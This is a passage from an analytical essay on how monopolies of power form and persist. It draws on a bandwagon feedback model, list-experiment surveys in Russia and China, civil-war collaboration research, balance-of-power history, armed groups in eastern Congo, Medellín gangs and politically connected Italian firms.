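log-odds of support next round = k(2s − 1) + h

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), which is 0 when support is 50 per cent and about 2.2 when it is 90 per cent. The number k measures how strongly people follow the majority. The number h covers everything else that draws people to the leader or repels them, such as good harvests or a dislike of his taxes. In the first case, h is 0, so only the leader's popularity affects whether people support him, and he starts with 52 per cent support.

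| Round | Support if k = 1.5 | Support if k = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 59.9% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 50.1% | 90.9% |

The lead fades when k is 1.5, but when k is 3 the leader's share of support passes 90 per cent in ten rounds and settles near 93. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of support brings k/2 points in the next round, so a small lead grows only if k is above 2. The existence of some people who like to back winners is therefore very weak evidence that a lead will grow, because there have to be enough of them and they have to respond strongly enough.

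Even with k at 3, an early lead grows only if it is large enough to outweigh any dislike of the leader. If people mildly dislike him (h = −0.1), a leader with 52 per cent support loses ground, and his lead grows only if he starts above about 55 per cent.

Once he is at 93 per cent, he is much harder to remove. If a famine lowers h by 0.3, he loses some supporters but stays in power. His position collapses only if h falls by more than about 0.42. After a fall of 0.45, his support remains above 70 per cent for about twenty rounds, then drops below 30 per cent within about eight more. As with Kuran's thresholds, an observer who saw only the level of support would have little warning. If a good harvest returned h to 0 after his fall, he would not regain power. His successor would keep the monopoly, because the majority would stay with the successor for the same reason it had once stayed with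 him.

Suppose that years of rule have made some people genuinely loyal, and that their loyalty adds 0.3 to h. It would then take an adverse shift of about 0.72 to bring him down. After a shift of 0.6, he settles at around 88 per cent, whereas without the loyalty he loses his majority by the ninth round and ends with about 3 per cent.

Siding with the expected winner can thus create a monopoly on its own if the pull of the majority is strong enough, and can sustain it through moderate setbacks. Adaptive preferences make the monopoly harder to dislodge, and fear would do the same. If police frightened people enough to add 0.3 to h, this would protect the leader exactly as well as loyalty does, at least for as long as he could pay the police.

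## Do preferences change, or only what people say and do?

Once a ruler can no longer pay his police, his survival depends on how many of his supporters were loyal rather than just frightened. That is hard to find out, because frightened supporters act loyal in public. Researchers have looked for evidence in civil wars, where people have to deal with more than one army, and in surveys that let people criticise the government without being identified as critics. They have also studied whether people's opinions changed when a regime fell or rewrote its schoolbooks.

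### Villagers and the nearest army

*A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), distinguishes support as an attitude from support as an action. Nobody can reliably observe attitudes in a war zone, so Kalyvas built his theory on actions and assumed nothing about what people privately want. His main claim is that an army gains collaborators by controlling territory. An army that holds a village day and night can protect the people who help it and find the people who help its enemy, while one that passes through once a week can't do either. As one side tightens its hold, more villagers feed it, carry its messages and inform on its opponents, including some who would have preferred the other side.

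Collaborators seldom admit what they did, so Kalyvas tested the theory mainly through its predictions about killing. An army that wants to kill particular people for what they have done needs informers, and informers need protection from the families of those they denounce. Few enemies remain to denounce where one army is in full control, and informing is too dangerous where two armies are evenly matched. Such selective killing should therefore be most common where one army has more control but the other can still reach the village. Kalyvas found broadly this pattern in 61 villages of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the occupation and civil war of 1943 and 1944. There was little selective killing in the evenly contested villages, although political hatred should have been at least as deadly there as elsewhere.

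Kalyvas had to reconstruct who controlled each village from archives and elderly people's memories. A more basic worry is that armies may have won control of some villages because those villages already favoured them. He argued that military resources generally outweigh people's pre-war sympathies. But sympathies formed during a war can matter a good deal. In the Spanish Civil War, local people were more willing to help Franco's authorities where the other side had killed their neighbours, because they wanted revenge.

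Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, refined and extended what he called the control-collaboration model. Others have put parts of it into mathematics. *Popular Support, Violence, and Territorial Control in Civil War* models civilians who must each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what their neighbours will do. In this model, superior force brings full cooperation only if people also expect to be punished for helping the enemy. An army of 300 facing 30 rebels may therefore get little help from villagers if it returns to barracks every evening. Kalyvas's theory also needs an account of how armies gain control in the first place. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, have begun to provide one by combining the theory with Fearon's work on bargaining and war.

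Political Violence at a Glance's *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine’s Front Lines* (2022) applies the theory to the Russian invasion. The mayor of Bucha, Anatoly Fedoruk, reported that some residents had given Russian troops the names and addresses of pro-Ukrainian activists and officials. The regional government in Kharkiv reported that civilians had handed over similar lists, which also named people with money. If these reports are accurate, they fit Kalyvas's account. But an army needs only a few informers in each town, so the reports are very weak evidence of what most residents wanted.

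### How to ask a dangerous question

In peacetime, the easiest way to learn whether people support a ruler is to ask them, but those who fear the police may lie. A list experiment makes it safer to tell the truth because respondents say only how many people on a list they support, not which ones. Researchers randomly assign each respondent to see either a list of, for example, three politicians or the same list with the ruler added. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the two groups' average answers should come from adding the ruler's name.

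*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015. In January, respondents who saw three other Russian politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those who also saw Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent of Russians supported Putin. When the same survey asked directly, 86 per cent said they did. The five-point gap was small enough to be due to chance, and other versions of the experiment gave similar results.

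The list doesn't protect respondents who support none of the four politicians, because their honest answer, "zero", reveals that they don't support Putin. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, an earlier memo on the same surveys, works out the worst case. About a third of those who saw Putin's name said they supported exactly one person on the list. If all of them actually supported nobody and were hiding it, Putin's true support would have been around 45 per cent. But that would mean no respondent supported Putin alone, which is hard to believe of the country's most popular politician.

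Another flaw works in the opposite direction: people may undercount when a list is longer, perhaps because a prominent name makes the others look worse. Researchers call this artificial deflation, and they can check for it with a placebo, a name that nobody has a reason to lie about. Frye and his colleagues used Fidel Castro. In 2015, 60 per cent of Russians said directly that they supported him, but the list experiment put his support at 51 per cent. Russians seem unlikely to have been afraid to admit disliking the former leader of Cuba, so the method probably lowered his rating by about nine points, as much as it lowered Putin's.

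The same team repeated the experiments between 2020 and 2022, when Russia had become more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gap between the direct answers and the lists had grown, with Putin appearing 10 to 20 points less popular in the lists. But the lists also made Castro, the placebo, appear less popular, so the method itself may have produced some or all of the gap.

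| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, from lists | Putin's gap | Castro's gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 points | 9 points |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 points | 22 points |
| June 2022, lists of politicians | 84% | 63% | 21 points | 14 points |
| June 2022, lists of statements | 84% | 55% | 29 points | 31 points |

Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves between minus 3 and plus 7 points that fear might explain, but this is a rough guide because each list estimate could easily be off by nine or ten points. In placebo tests, the lists also showed less support than direct questions did, by 22 points for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and 12 for the businessman Pavel Grudinin. Supporting Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, was risky, so the lists should have shown more support for him than the direct question did, yet both showed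 roughly 20 per cent. If the lists understated his support as they did Castro's, he was considerably more popular than Russians admitted.

Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated. The alternative is that Russians were as nervous about Castro and Brezhnev as about their own president, which seems unlikely. Putin's support also rose sharply in both the lists and the direct question after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when dissent became more dangerous. Fear might explain the rise in the direct answers, but it is a weaker explanation for the rise in the lists, which are supposed to conceal who said what.

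### What the lists show in China

List experiments in China have found a larger gap. In June 2020, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online. Asked directly, 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the lists put support at 65 to 70 per cent. The share who agreed that the government worked for the people was 91 per cent when asked directly and about 65 per cent from the lists. For the view that China's system of government was best, the figures were 86 per cent and just over 50 per cent. The surveys also asked people who wouldn't join a protest why. Only 8 per cent of them said directly that they feared the consequences, but the lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40 per cent of respondents from protesting. A survey of different people that November gave similar results.

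The gap is 24 to 29 points for Xi, about 26 for the government's work and about 35 for the system of government. Artificial deflation can be about this large, since Castro's largest gap in Russia was 31 points, but it lowers list estimates and so doesn't explain why the estimate for fear rose. Careless answers could explain both changes, but only if they were extremely common. Someone who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, and so counts as half a supporter, which pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent. About 60 per cent of respondents would have had to answer at random to bring Xi's support down from 94 per cent to about 67, and about 75 per cent to raise fear from 8 to 40 per cent. The researchers also got much the same results after leaving out people who seemed inattentive.

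The answers of ethnic minorities are perhaps the best evidence that fear affected what people said. When asked directly, minority respondents were more likely than Han respondents to say they supported Xi. In the lists, support was about 20 points higher among Han respondents than among minorities. A flaw in the method could explain this reversal only if it affected the two groups very differently, whereas minorities in China have an obvious reason to be more careful about what they say.

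Other evidence suggests that concealment is less common. An earlier list experiment in China found none, and another, on trust in local and central government, put it at 5 to 14 points. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pools earlier list experiments and estimates that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites Chinese experiments in which people's answers were no more politically correct when they were told that the Communist Party was connected with the survey. Fear of the party should have made them more careful, unless they assumed that it could read their answers anyway.

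A major political purge in Shanghai in 2006 happened to overlap with a nationwide survey, which gave researchers more direct evidence of the effect of fear because they could compare answers from before and after the purge. Expressed support for the government rose sharply after the purge, while an indirect measure of actual support fell. The gap widened most among people who had access to other sources of information but were vulnerable to punishment by the state. The result depends on how well a set of survey questions captured actual support.

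### When popularity is the reason for support

Both Kuran's falsifiers and people who back the likely winner keep their private opinions. Experiments in four Russian surveys suggest that expectations can also affect the opinions themselves. Information that made Putin look less popular made respondents less likely to support him, while information that made him look more popular had no effect. The researchers combined this test with list experiments and concluded that people had really changed their minds.

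Such supporters sincerely approve of the ruler, but partly because they think others do, and they may stop approving when they learn otherwise. In Kuran's model, a collapse reveals opposition that already existed. If many people's opinions depend on the ruler's reputation, a collapse would also create new opposition as it went along. But the experiments measured reactions only within a survey, and people who read one discouraging statistic may forget it within a week.

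### East Germans after communism

If a ruler has really changed people's preferences, the change should outlast the ruler. East Germany is a useful test because its communist government fell quickly and its former citizens were included in a large survey for years afterwards. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) uses this survey to compare former East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002. Respondents said whether the state or private organisations should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care.

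In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to do it, depending on the question. These figures account for income, education, age and employment, so the gap was not just due to East Germans being poorer. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine what happens to people, which communist schools had taught. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at this rate it would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

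The comparison works only if the two populations would have thought alike without communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln pointed out that average incomes in the two parts of Germany were almost identical before the war. But Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found from county records that the areas on either side of the later border already differed in the 1920s. In December 1924 left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in what became East Germany and 25.4 per cent in what became West Germany. The Communist Party's share was almost twice as high in the East. Industrial workers made up more of the labour force there, and fewer people were self-employed.

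Migration then probably widened the difference. Between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, about a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West. Those who left were better educated than the West Germans they joined and favored a smaller role for the state. The people who stayed were probably more receptive to communism on average. Part of the gap in 1997 could therefore predate the regime or come from the departure of people who disliked it.

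This objection also weakens what looks like one of the best pieces of evidence. The gap between East and West was only 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, compared with 21 to 49 points among those born in or before 1930. The older group had lived under communism for longer, as Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln emphasised. But its members had also been adults when the border was still fairly open, and the ones who most disliked the system had the best chance to leave. Selection could produce a similar age pattern.

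The narrowing of the gap is harder to explain away, because living under West German institutions shouldn't have changed East Germans' answers if they had simply always been different. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that about two-thirds of the narrowing between 1997 and 2002 came from individuals who changed their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. But researchers who added the survey's 2017 results found that individuals had, on average, stopped converging after 2002. Young people born after reunification to East German parents still favoured the state more than those with West German parents, wherever they lived. Bowles described this kind of inheritance, though parents may be handing down attitudes from the 1920s as well as from the communist period.

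Even if the regime caused the whole gap, it led many East Germans to want a protective state without making them loyal to the ruling party. A secret ballot that voters trust should separate real loyalty from pretence. In the free election of March 1990, after four decades in power, the renamed party won only about 16 per cent of the vote in East Germany.

### A new set of textbooks

China's reform of its school curriculum allows a cleaner comparison, because the government changed what students read but kept most other things the same. Between 2004 and 2010, the Communist Party introduced new high school politics textbooks with the declared aim of giving students a "correct worldview". Provinces adopted the books in different years, and two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could have studied different textbooks.

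Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had studied under the old or the new curriculum. They measured the difference in opinion between adjacent year groups in provinces that switched books, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in other provinces. The result should be the effect of the books, because the subtraction removes lasting differences between provinces and any general drift in young people's opinions.

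Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unrestricted democracy, as the government had intended. The changes amounted to 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, which would move a student from the middle of the class to between the 54th and 58th percentile. Cantoni and his co-authors also estimated, for each intended view, the share of students who adopted it among those who wouldn't otherwise have held it. The median share was 8 per cent, at or above the top of the range they cite for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

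The students don't seem to have been just reciting the right answers, because the government also wanted them to care more about the environment, and their opinions on that moved slightly the other way. They didn't become more trusting in general, since their trust in banks, foreign investors and charities stayed the same. They also invested less in stocks and bonds, which suggests that some of them believed what they had read about markets. Their political behaviour did not change measurably, though undergraduates in Beijing had few opportunities to do anything political.

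The students surveyed were at Peking University, which admits some of the country's best, so they may have absorbed the textbooks more thoroughly than most teenagers, or questioned them more. Students who used the old books had also received a communist political education, so the comparison measures only the effect of the revision. The total effect of years of official teaching could be much larger. Even so, Cantoni and colleagues provide the best evidence in this field that a government can deliberately change what people think, and that the change can last at least until students are at university.

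### Learning to like what one can't avoid

Psychologists have proposed that people's opinions can adapt without any teaching. In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced system justification theory, the idea that people are motivated to see the social order they live in as fair and legitimate. Believing that they depend on an unjust order makes people uncomfortable, and approving of the order relieves the discomfort. A bold version of the theory predicts that the worst-off will sometimes defend the order more strongly than the privileged, because they have more discomfort to relieve.

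Mark Brandt tested this prediction in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), using survey answers from about 150,000 people in the United States and around the world. In most cases the effect was close to zero or went the other way. Other critics, including Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears, argue that disadvantaged people may support a system because they hope their own group will rise within it, so psychologists don't need a special motive to explain that support.

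A more modest idea, that people warm to whatever they can no longer prevent, has some support. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Kristin Laurin (2018) found that Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his first inauguration than just before it. His policies had hardly had time to affect anyone, so the change probably came from his now being in office. Elster's fox similarly adjusts its preferences to what it can get. Such acceptance may fade once the ruler no longer seems inevitable.

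### Force that makes enemies

Force can also turn people against whoever uses it. Kalyvas (2004) argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that indiscriminate violence, meaning violence against people because of their group rather than their actions, is often counterproductive. If an army burns every house in a village after an ambush, a villager who refused to help the rebels loses as much as one who hid their weapons. Joining the rebels may then offer villagers some protection, which obeying the army does not.

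In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found evidence of this in the Vietnam War. The American military rated the security of South Vietnamese hamlets using 169 questions. A computer turned the answers into a score and rounded it to a whole grade, which planners used in deciding where to bomb. Hamlets just above and just below a rounding point were practically identical, but those with the worse grade were more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin could therefore compare similar places that were bombed different amounts.

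Bombing strengthened the insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had an active communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 38 per cent. It also weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups. Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a military boundary, where the US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side and the Marines put more effort into working with villagers on the other. The Army's side had more insurgent attacks, and its residents had a lower opinion of the Americans.

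These results count against the simple claim that people side with whoever has more force, since the Americans had far more of it. But they fit Kalyvas's theory, because aircraft can destroy a hamlet without controlling it, and guerrillas could still visit at night. It is less clear how many villagers had changed their minds, as the squads may have moved into places where the government had lost control.

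A much longer record comes from Ukraine, where more than three million people starved to death between 1932 and 1934 after Stalin's government seized grain and punished whole villages for delivering too little. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov, 2019) follows local political behaviour there over eight decades. While Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, the communities that had suffered most in the famine behaved more loyally than the others. When the threat receded, they showed more opposition.

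Stalin may have treated some districts more harshly because they were already hostile to him, which would make it hard to tell what effect the famine itself had. Rozenas and Zhukov tried to separate the two by using differences in the weather, which made the famine worse in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. They could do less to account for changes in the population over time. People died, moved away and arrived from elsewhere, so much of the later opposition must have come from people who knew of the famine only through their families or neighbours.

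The reversal fits much better with people complying out of fear and passing on their resentment than with terror making them loyal. In the feedback calculation with k and h, such terror would raise h while the police were strong but leave it lower than before once they were gone. The ruler would be obeyed for a long time but end up in a worse position. Fear of punishment also helps reconcile the famine with the bombing, because Soviet officials and police stayed in the villages after the famine and could punish dissent, whereas bomber crews flew home.

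### How much support each kind of shift explains

Siding with the expected winner explains the most about people's behavior where armies are closest. When a village changes hands and its people begin feeding a different army within days, hardly any of that change can come from new convictions. There is no comparable estimate for peacetime. Opinion polls miss support that consists of obeying without approving. A man who says he dislikes the president but still pays his taxes would not be counted as a supporter.

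Most people who tell pollsters they support Putin or Xi seem to mean it. Going by the placebos, pretense may have accounted for between 0 and about 7 of the 84 points of professed support for Putin in Russia in June 2022. In China the lists, taken at face value, suggest that roughly three in ten of Xi's professed supporters were pretending. The true proportion could be lower if the method exaggerates pretense, or higher if people distrusted the lists too.

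People may approve of a ruler without their wants having adapted to his power. Their incomes may have risen, censors may hide his failures, or they may have agreed with him to begin with. The measured effects of rule on what people want are modest. After four decades of communism, there was a gap of about 15 points in attitudes to welfare, part of which probably predated communism, and a new set of textbooks changed the views of 8 in every 100 persuadable students. Neither figure measures whether people stay loyal to a ruler who has visibly weakened, and a monopoly needs that loyalty to outlast the advantage that created it.

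## Do rivals submit or combine? Evidence from states, armed groups and firms

Villagers usually deal with an army one household at a time, but a rival state, gang or company may be big enough to stop the strongest one. Waltz expected such rivals to combine against whoever gets ahead. If they tend to give in to the leader or join it instead, a monopoly can form even though rulers have only modest effects on what ordinary people want.

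### Eight systems of states

Scholars developed the theory of balancing to explain modern Europe, and most of the evidence for it came from there. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other periods and regions: the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. These cases were a fair test of Waltz's claim that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

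Kaufman and colleagues defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they called a system hierarchical if one state dominated most of it. Rome qualifies, although the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes stayed outside its control. This standard is easier to meet than a monopoly of force, since a client king may keep his own army. Kaufman and colleagues examined states' behaviour as well as the results. If states formed alliances, armed themselves and copied the leader's methods but still lost, the theory would be right about what states try to do but wrong about whether it works.

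In the eight case studies, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". The studies are good evidence that balancing can fail in very different places, but weaker evidence of how often it fails. Assyria, Rome and the Qin dynasty are famous because they won, and a system whose members kept one another small for centuries would attract fewer historians.

Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* asks why rival states checked two leading kingdoms, Wei and Qi, but not Qin, which had conquered all the others by 221 BCE. When Wei besieged the capital of Zhao in the 350s BCE, Qi marched on Wei itself, and Wei's army had to hurry home. About a dozen years later, Qi rescued Han in much the same way. Qi then became the threat, and in 284 BCE a coalition that included Qin crushed it. That defeat ruined one of the few kingdoms strong enough to stop Qin.

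### Why coalitions come apart

Stopping a leader benefits everyone it threatens, including those who don't help. Suppose four bands hold 25 farms each, and the leader, a larger fifth band, threatens them all. Each band that resists loses the equivalent of 10 farms. If all four resist, they are safe. If one stays out, the other three still have a 70 per cent chance of winning. A band therefore expects to lose 7.5 farms by staying out (a 30 per cent chance of losing 25) and 10 by joining the other three, so it stays out. If every band reasons like this, the leader takes all 100 farms.

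Suppose that without the fourth band the coalition would have only an even chance of winning. The band would then lose 12.5 farms on average by staying out, so it would rather fight. But the leader can keep it out by giving it 6 farms, even if the band might later lose those too. Qin similarly offered individual kingdoms peace or territory to leave coalitions, and it befriended distant kingdoms while attacking near ones. Qi, the farthest kingdom, stood aside while Qin destroyed the other five between 230 and 222 BCE, and then surrendered almost without a fight.

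Old quarrels and the movements of armies can also decide who resists. When Xerxes of Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, the Thessalians in the north first asked the southern cities for help. The cities sent troops to defend a pass, but decided they couldn't hold it and withdrew. The Thessalians then went over to Persia, though they may have liked Persian rule no better than before. Argos, an old enemy of Sparta, stayed neutral. About thirty cities led by Sparta and Athens fought on and won.

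The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states balance against a stronger power to keep what they have, but join it to get a share of what it takes. A state that is content with its borders will therefore react differently to a rising power than one that wants its neighbour's land. Schweller called states that join for gain jackals. Mussolini's Italy, for example, entered the Second World War on Germany's side on 10 June 1940, four days before German troops entered Paris.

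The states Schweller calls jackals keep the same goals when they join a stronger side, and they stay only while they benefit. Italy changed sides in 1943 and Romania in 1944. Schweller also described states that join a leader because they believe it is the wave of the future. Joining for this reason comes closer to a change of preferences, though a government may also adopt a creed because it expects the creed to win.

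### What defenders of balancing can reply

Europe remains the best case for the view that rivals combine against a dominant power, because nobody from Louis XIV to Hitler kept control of the continent. But Kaufman and colleagues observe that most scholars question whether alliances and arms races explain this. New powers also kept entering from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, with resources that would-be conquerors couldn't match. A system that already covers the whole world has no outside powers left to enter it.

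*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review essay on four books about balance-of-power theory, concludes that at most a "weak" version of the theory can survive. According to Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a summary by the essay's author, the weak version keeps Waltz's account of the pressures on states but separates it from his predictions about the outcome. A defender can still say that a leading state alarms the others and that they look for ways to resist, but the weak version doesn't predict that they will prevent a monopoly.

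Incentives can explain most of these failures without any change in what people wanted. The effect of preferences is easier to see in resistance, since people attached to a local identity rebel more readily against an empire and make it harder to hold. East Asia may be an exception. Korea and Vietnam accepted a lower rank than Ming China, and David Kang's chapter in the book attributes the region's stability to a mixture of China's power, trade, Chinese identity and hierarchy among states. China's size alone could have produced much of the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much ideas about identity and hierarchy contributed.

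### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Some of the best evidence on armed groups comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) studied how armed groups reacted when a mineral suddenly became more valuable. His surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and their 411 mines from 1995 to 2013. In each village, they spent a week training local experts to compile a record, interviewed six to eight households in private and then compared the accounts. Such memories are imperfect, but residents were more likely to remember an armed group's arrival than exact sums of money.

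Coltan is a bulky ore that manufacturers use in electronics. After Sony announced its PlayStation 2 console in 2000, speculative buying pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. The boom began with fighting, as the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points that year, compared with 25 points in gold areas.

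Armed groups then settled at many of the mines. They blocked the path, inspected the carriers' loads, took a share and often guarded the mine, as Olson's stationary bandit would. Sánchez de la Sierra's estimates imply that a price rise on this scale made a single group about 13 percentage points more likely to monopolise force at a coltan mine. The effect came mainly from mines near airstrips, because the roads were so poor that coltan had to leave by plane.

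Gold is much easier to hide than coltan. A miner digs out about 20 kilograms of coltan a day but at most about 10 grams of gold, which he can conceal in his clothes or swallow, so a roadblock is of little use. When gold rose to as much as six times its earlier price, armed groups set up monopolies in the villages where miners' families spent their money. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed food markets and more often created an administration to collect the taxes. A sixfold price rise made a monopoly in the village roughly 20 percentage points more likely, while the effect at the gold mines could easily be due to chance. The ease of hiding gold changed where monopolies formed and what they taxed, but it didn't prevent them.

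Part of this contrast may reflect which armed groups were present during each boom. Congolese army units that ran private protection rackets were absent during the coltan boom but common during the gold boom. The gold result weakens when Sánchez de la Sierra leaves these units out.

Armed groups could control villages without the villagers' approval. Households in one province said they had regarded village militias as legitimate in 75 per cent of the episodes in which a militia controlled their village. For groups representing outsiders, the figure was only 17 per cent, but these groups accounted for 37 per cent of all episodes of control in the surveyed villages. Armed groups ran propaganda campaigns in 41 per cent of episodes. Whether or not the campaigns worked, groups had sufficient reason to settle if there was ore to tax and they had enough guns to keep others away.

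The monopolies also outlived the boom. Taxation and protection at the coltan mines took three to six years to fall back to the level elsewhere. Traders had stockpiled ore, hoping the price would recover, which kept local prices up, but according to Sánchez de la Sierra this doesn't explain why the groups stayed.

Yet no group grew large enough to absorb the rest. The strongest groups took the most profitable sites, and one organisation controlled 108 villages in 2017, but 132 armed groups were still active in the region that year. An advantage at one mine evidently did not become an advantage across the region, perhaps because armies struggle to hold distant mines in a country with hardly any roads. The evidence supports the five-step argument much better locally than regionally.

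### Sharing a city with the state

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a well-funded government, about as many police per head as Los Angeles, and some 350 street gangs. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups there and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Virtually every poor or middle-income neighbourhood has a gang, known as a combo, which typically controls the local drug trade. Many combos also break up fights, punish thieves and collect debts, and charge households about one dollar a week and businesses about two. About half of the residents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay. In 31 per cent of these neighbourhoods, residents said that the gang responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did.

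Blattman and colleagues found that gangs in Medellín ruled more where the state was closer. If the state and the gangs were competing for the same customers, more policing should have had the opposite effect. The study used a change in the city's boundaries in 1987, when it went from 6 districts to 16. Blocks on opposite sides of a new border were then served by different police stations and municipal offices, some farther away than others. The city more than doubled its police per head over the next three decades, so it mattered more which side of the border a block was on. By 2019, blocks 400 metres closer to the state had about 24 per cent more gang rule. The effect was large near profitable drug markets and almost absent far from them.

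Gang leaders said that a robbery or a murder brings in police, who scare off buyers and seize drugs. Keeping order keeps the police away, so it is worth more to a gang where the police are near. Blattman and colleagues modeled this with the ratio form of the contest function. The gang keeps a share g/(g + s) of its possible drug income, where g is the gang's effort and s is the state's. One more unit of gang effort raises that share by about s/(g + s)². The table gives an invented case in which the gang's effort is 30 and the income at stake is 1,000.

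| State effort | Value to the gang of a little more effort |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 7.4 |
| 120 | 5.3 |

Pressure from the state makes the gang try harder until the two are evenly matched, after which more pressure discourages it. The gang also loses some paying customers when the state offers better protection, so it rules more only if its drug profits outweigh that loss. This helps explain why gangs seldom try to rule rich neighbourhoods, where they could earn a lot from drugs but the state is firmly established.

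The experiment has weak points. No block-by-block records of gangs exist from before 1987, so nobody can confirm that the paired blocks started out with a similar gang presence. The state responded to disputes only about 11 per cent better on the closer blocks, which could be due to chance, although residents there did find the state easier to reach.

The gang leaders also believed that if they governed well, residents would hide them and refuse to inform on them. The survey doesn't support this. On average, gangs ruled more on blocks closer to the state, but residents there trusted them no more, and near the drug markets trust in both the gang and the state was lower. In all, 46 per cent of residents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its gang. A gang can keep the police away by keeping the street quiet, even if residents don't like it, so incentives are enough to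 explain why it governs.

Medellín also shows that other rulers can persist under a monopoly of force. The gangs avoid murders because these bring in specialised units that are hard to bribe or frighten. The state can therefore overrule any one gang if it is willing to commit the resources, but until it does, the gang may settle most quarrels on its street. The gangs have not merged either. Between 17 and 19 larger, mafia-like groups supply them with drugs, help them coordinate prices and regulate their conflicts, much as Cowen feared a network of protective agencies would. But most of the gangs still choose their own leaders and keep their own profits.

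### Firms with friends in politics

A company in a well-policed country can't use violence against its competitors, but it may gain from the state's power to inspect, license and fine them. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, studied this in Italy with records of firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014. In a presentation of the work, they noted that economists usually assume an entrant with a better product or technology can replace an established firm. In their own model, firms can use political connections to lighten the burden of regulation, so a better entrant may be unable to replace an established firm.

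Suppose an established firm makes a chair for 80 euros and spends another 20 on permits and paperwork. A newcomer who can make the same chair for 70, and also pays 20 for permits and paperwork, has a total cost of 90 and can undercut the established firm. If a friend in the town hall then reduces the established firm's permit and paperwork costs to 5, its total falls to 85 and the newcomer fails. The immediate gain is that the connected firm wastes less on paperwork, but the industry loses the newcomer's cheaper method of making chairs.

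The Italian records are consistent with this. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in revenue and employment, but they did not become more productive. Akcigit and colleagues confirmed this last pattern by comparing firms just above and just below a cut-off, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlets in Vietnam. Industries with more connected firms also had worse "firm dynamics", the process by which new firms enter and grow and weak ones shrink or close.

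The findings about market leaders and whole industries are less certain than the one about growth. A large firm may have more political connections because it employs more people, and firms in a stagnant industry may turn to politicians because they have run out of better ideas. But the pattern doesn't depend on anyone's preferences changing, since customers can like a newcomer's product as much as before and never get the chance to buy it.

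Competitors could respond by making political connections of their own. That might reduce the leader's advantage, but firms would then compete for favours as well as customers. The competitors would neither submit to the leader nor form a coalition, and newcomers would face several connected firms instead of one.

### When a lead deters and when it provokes

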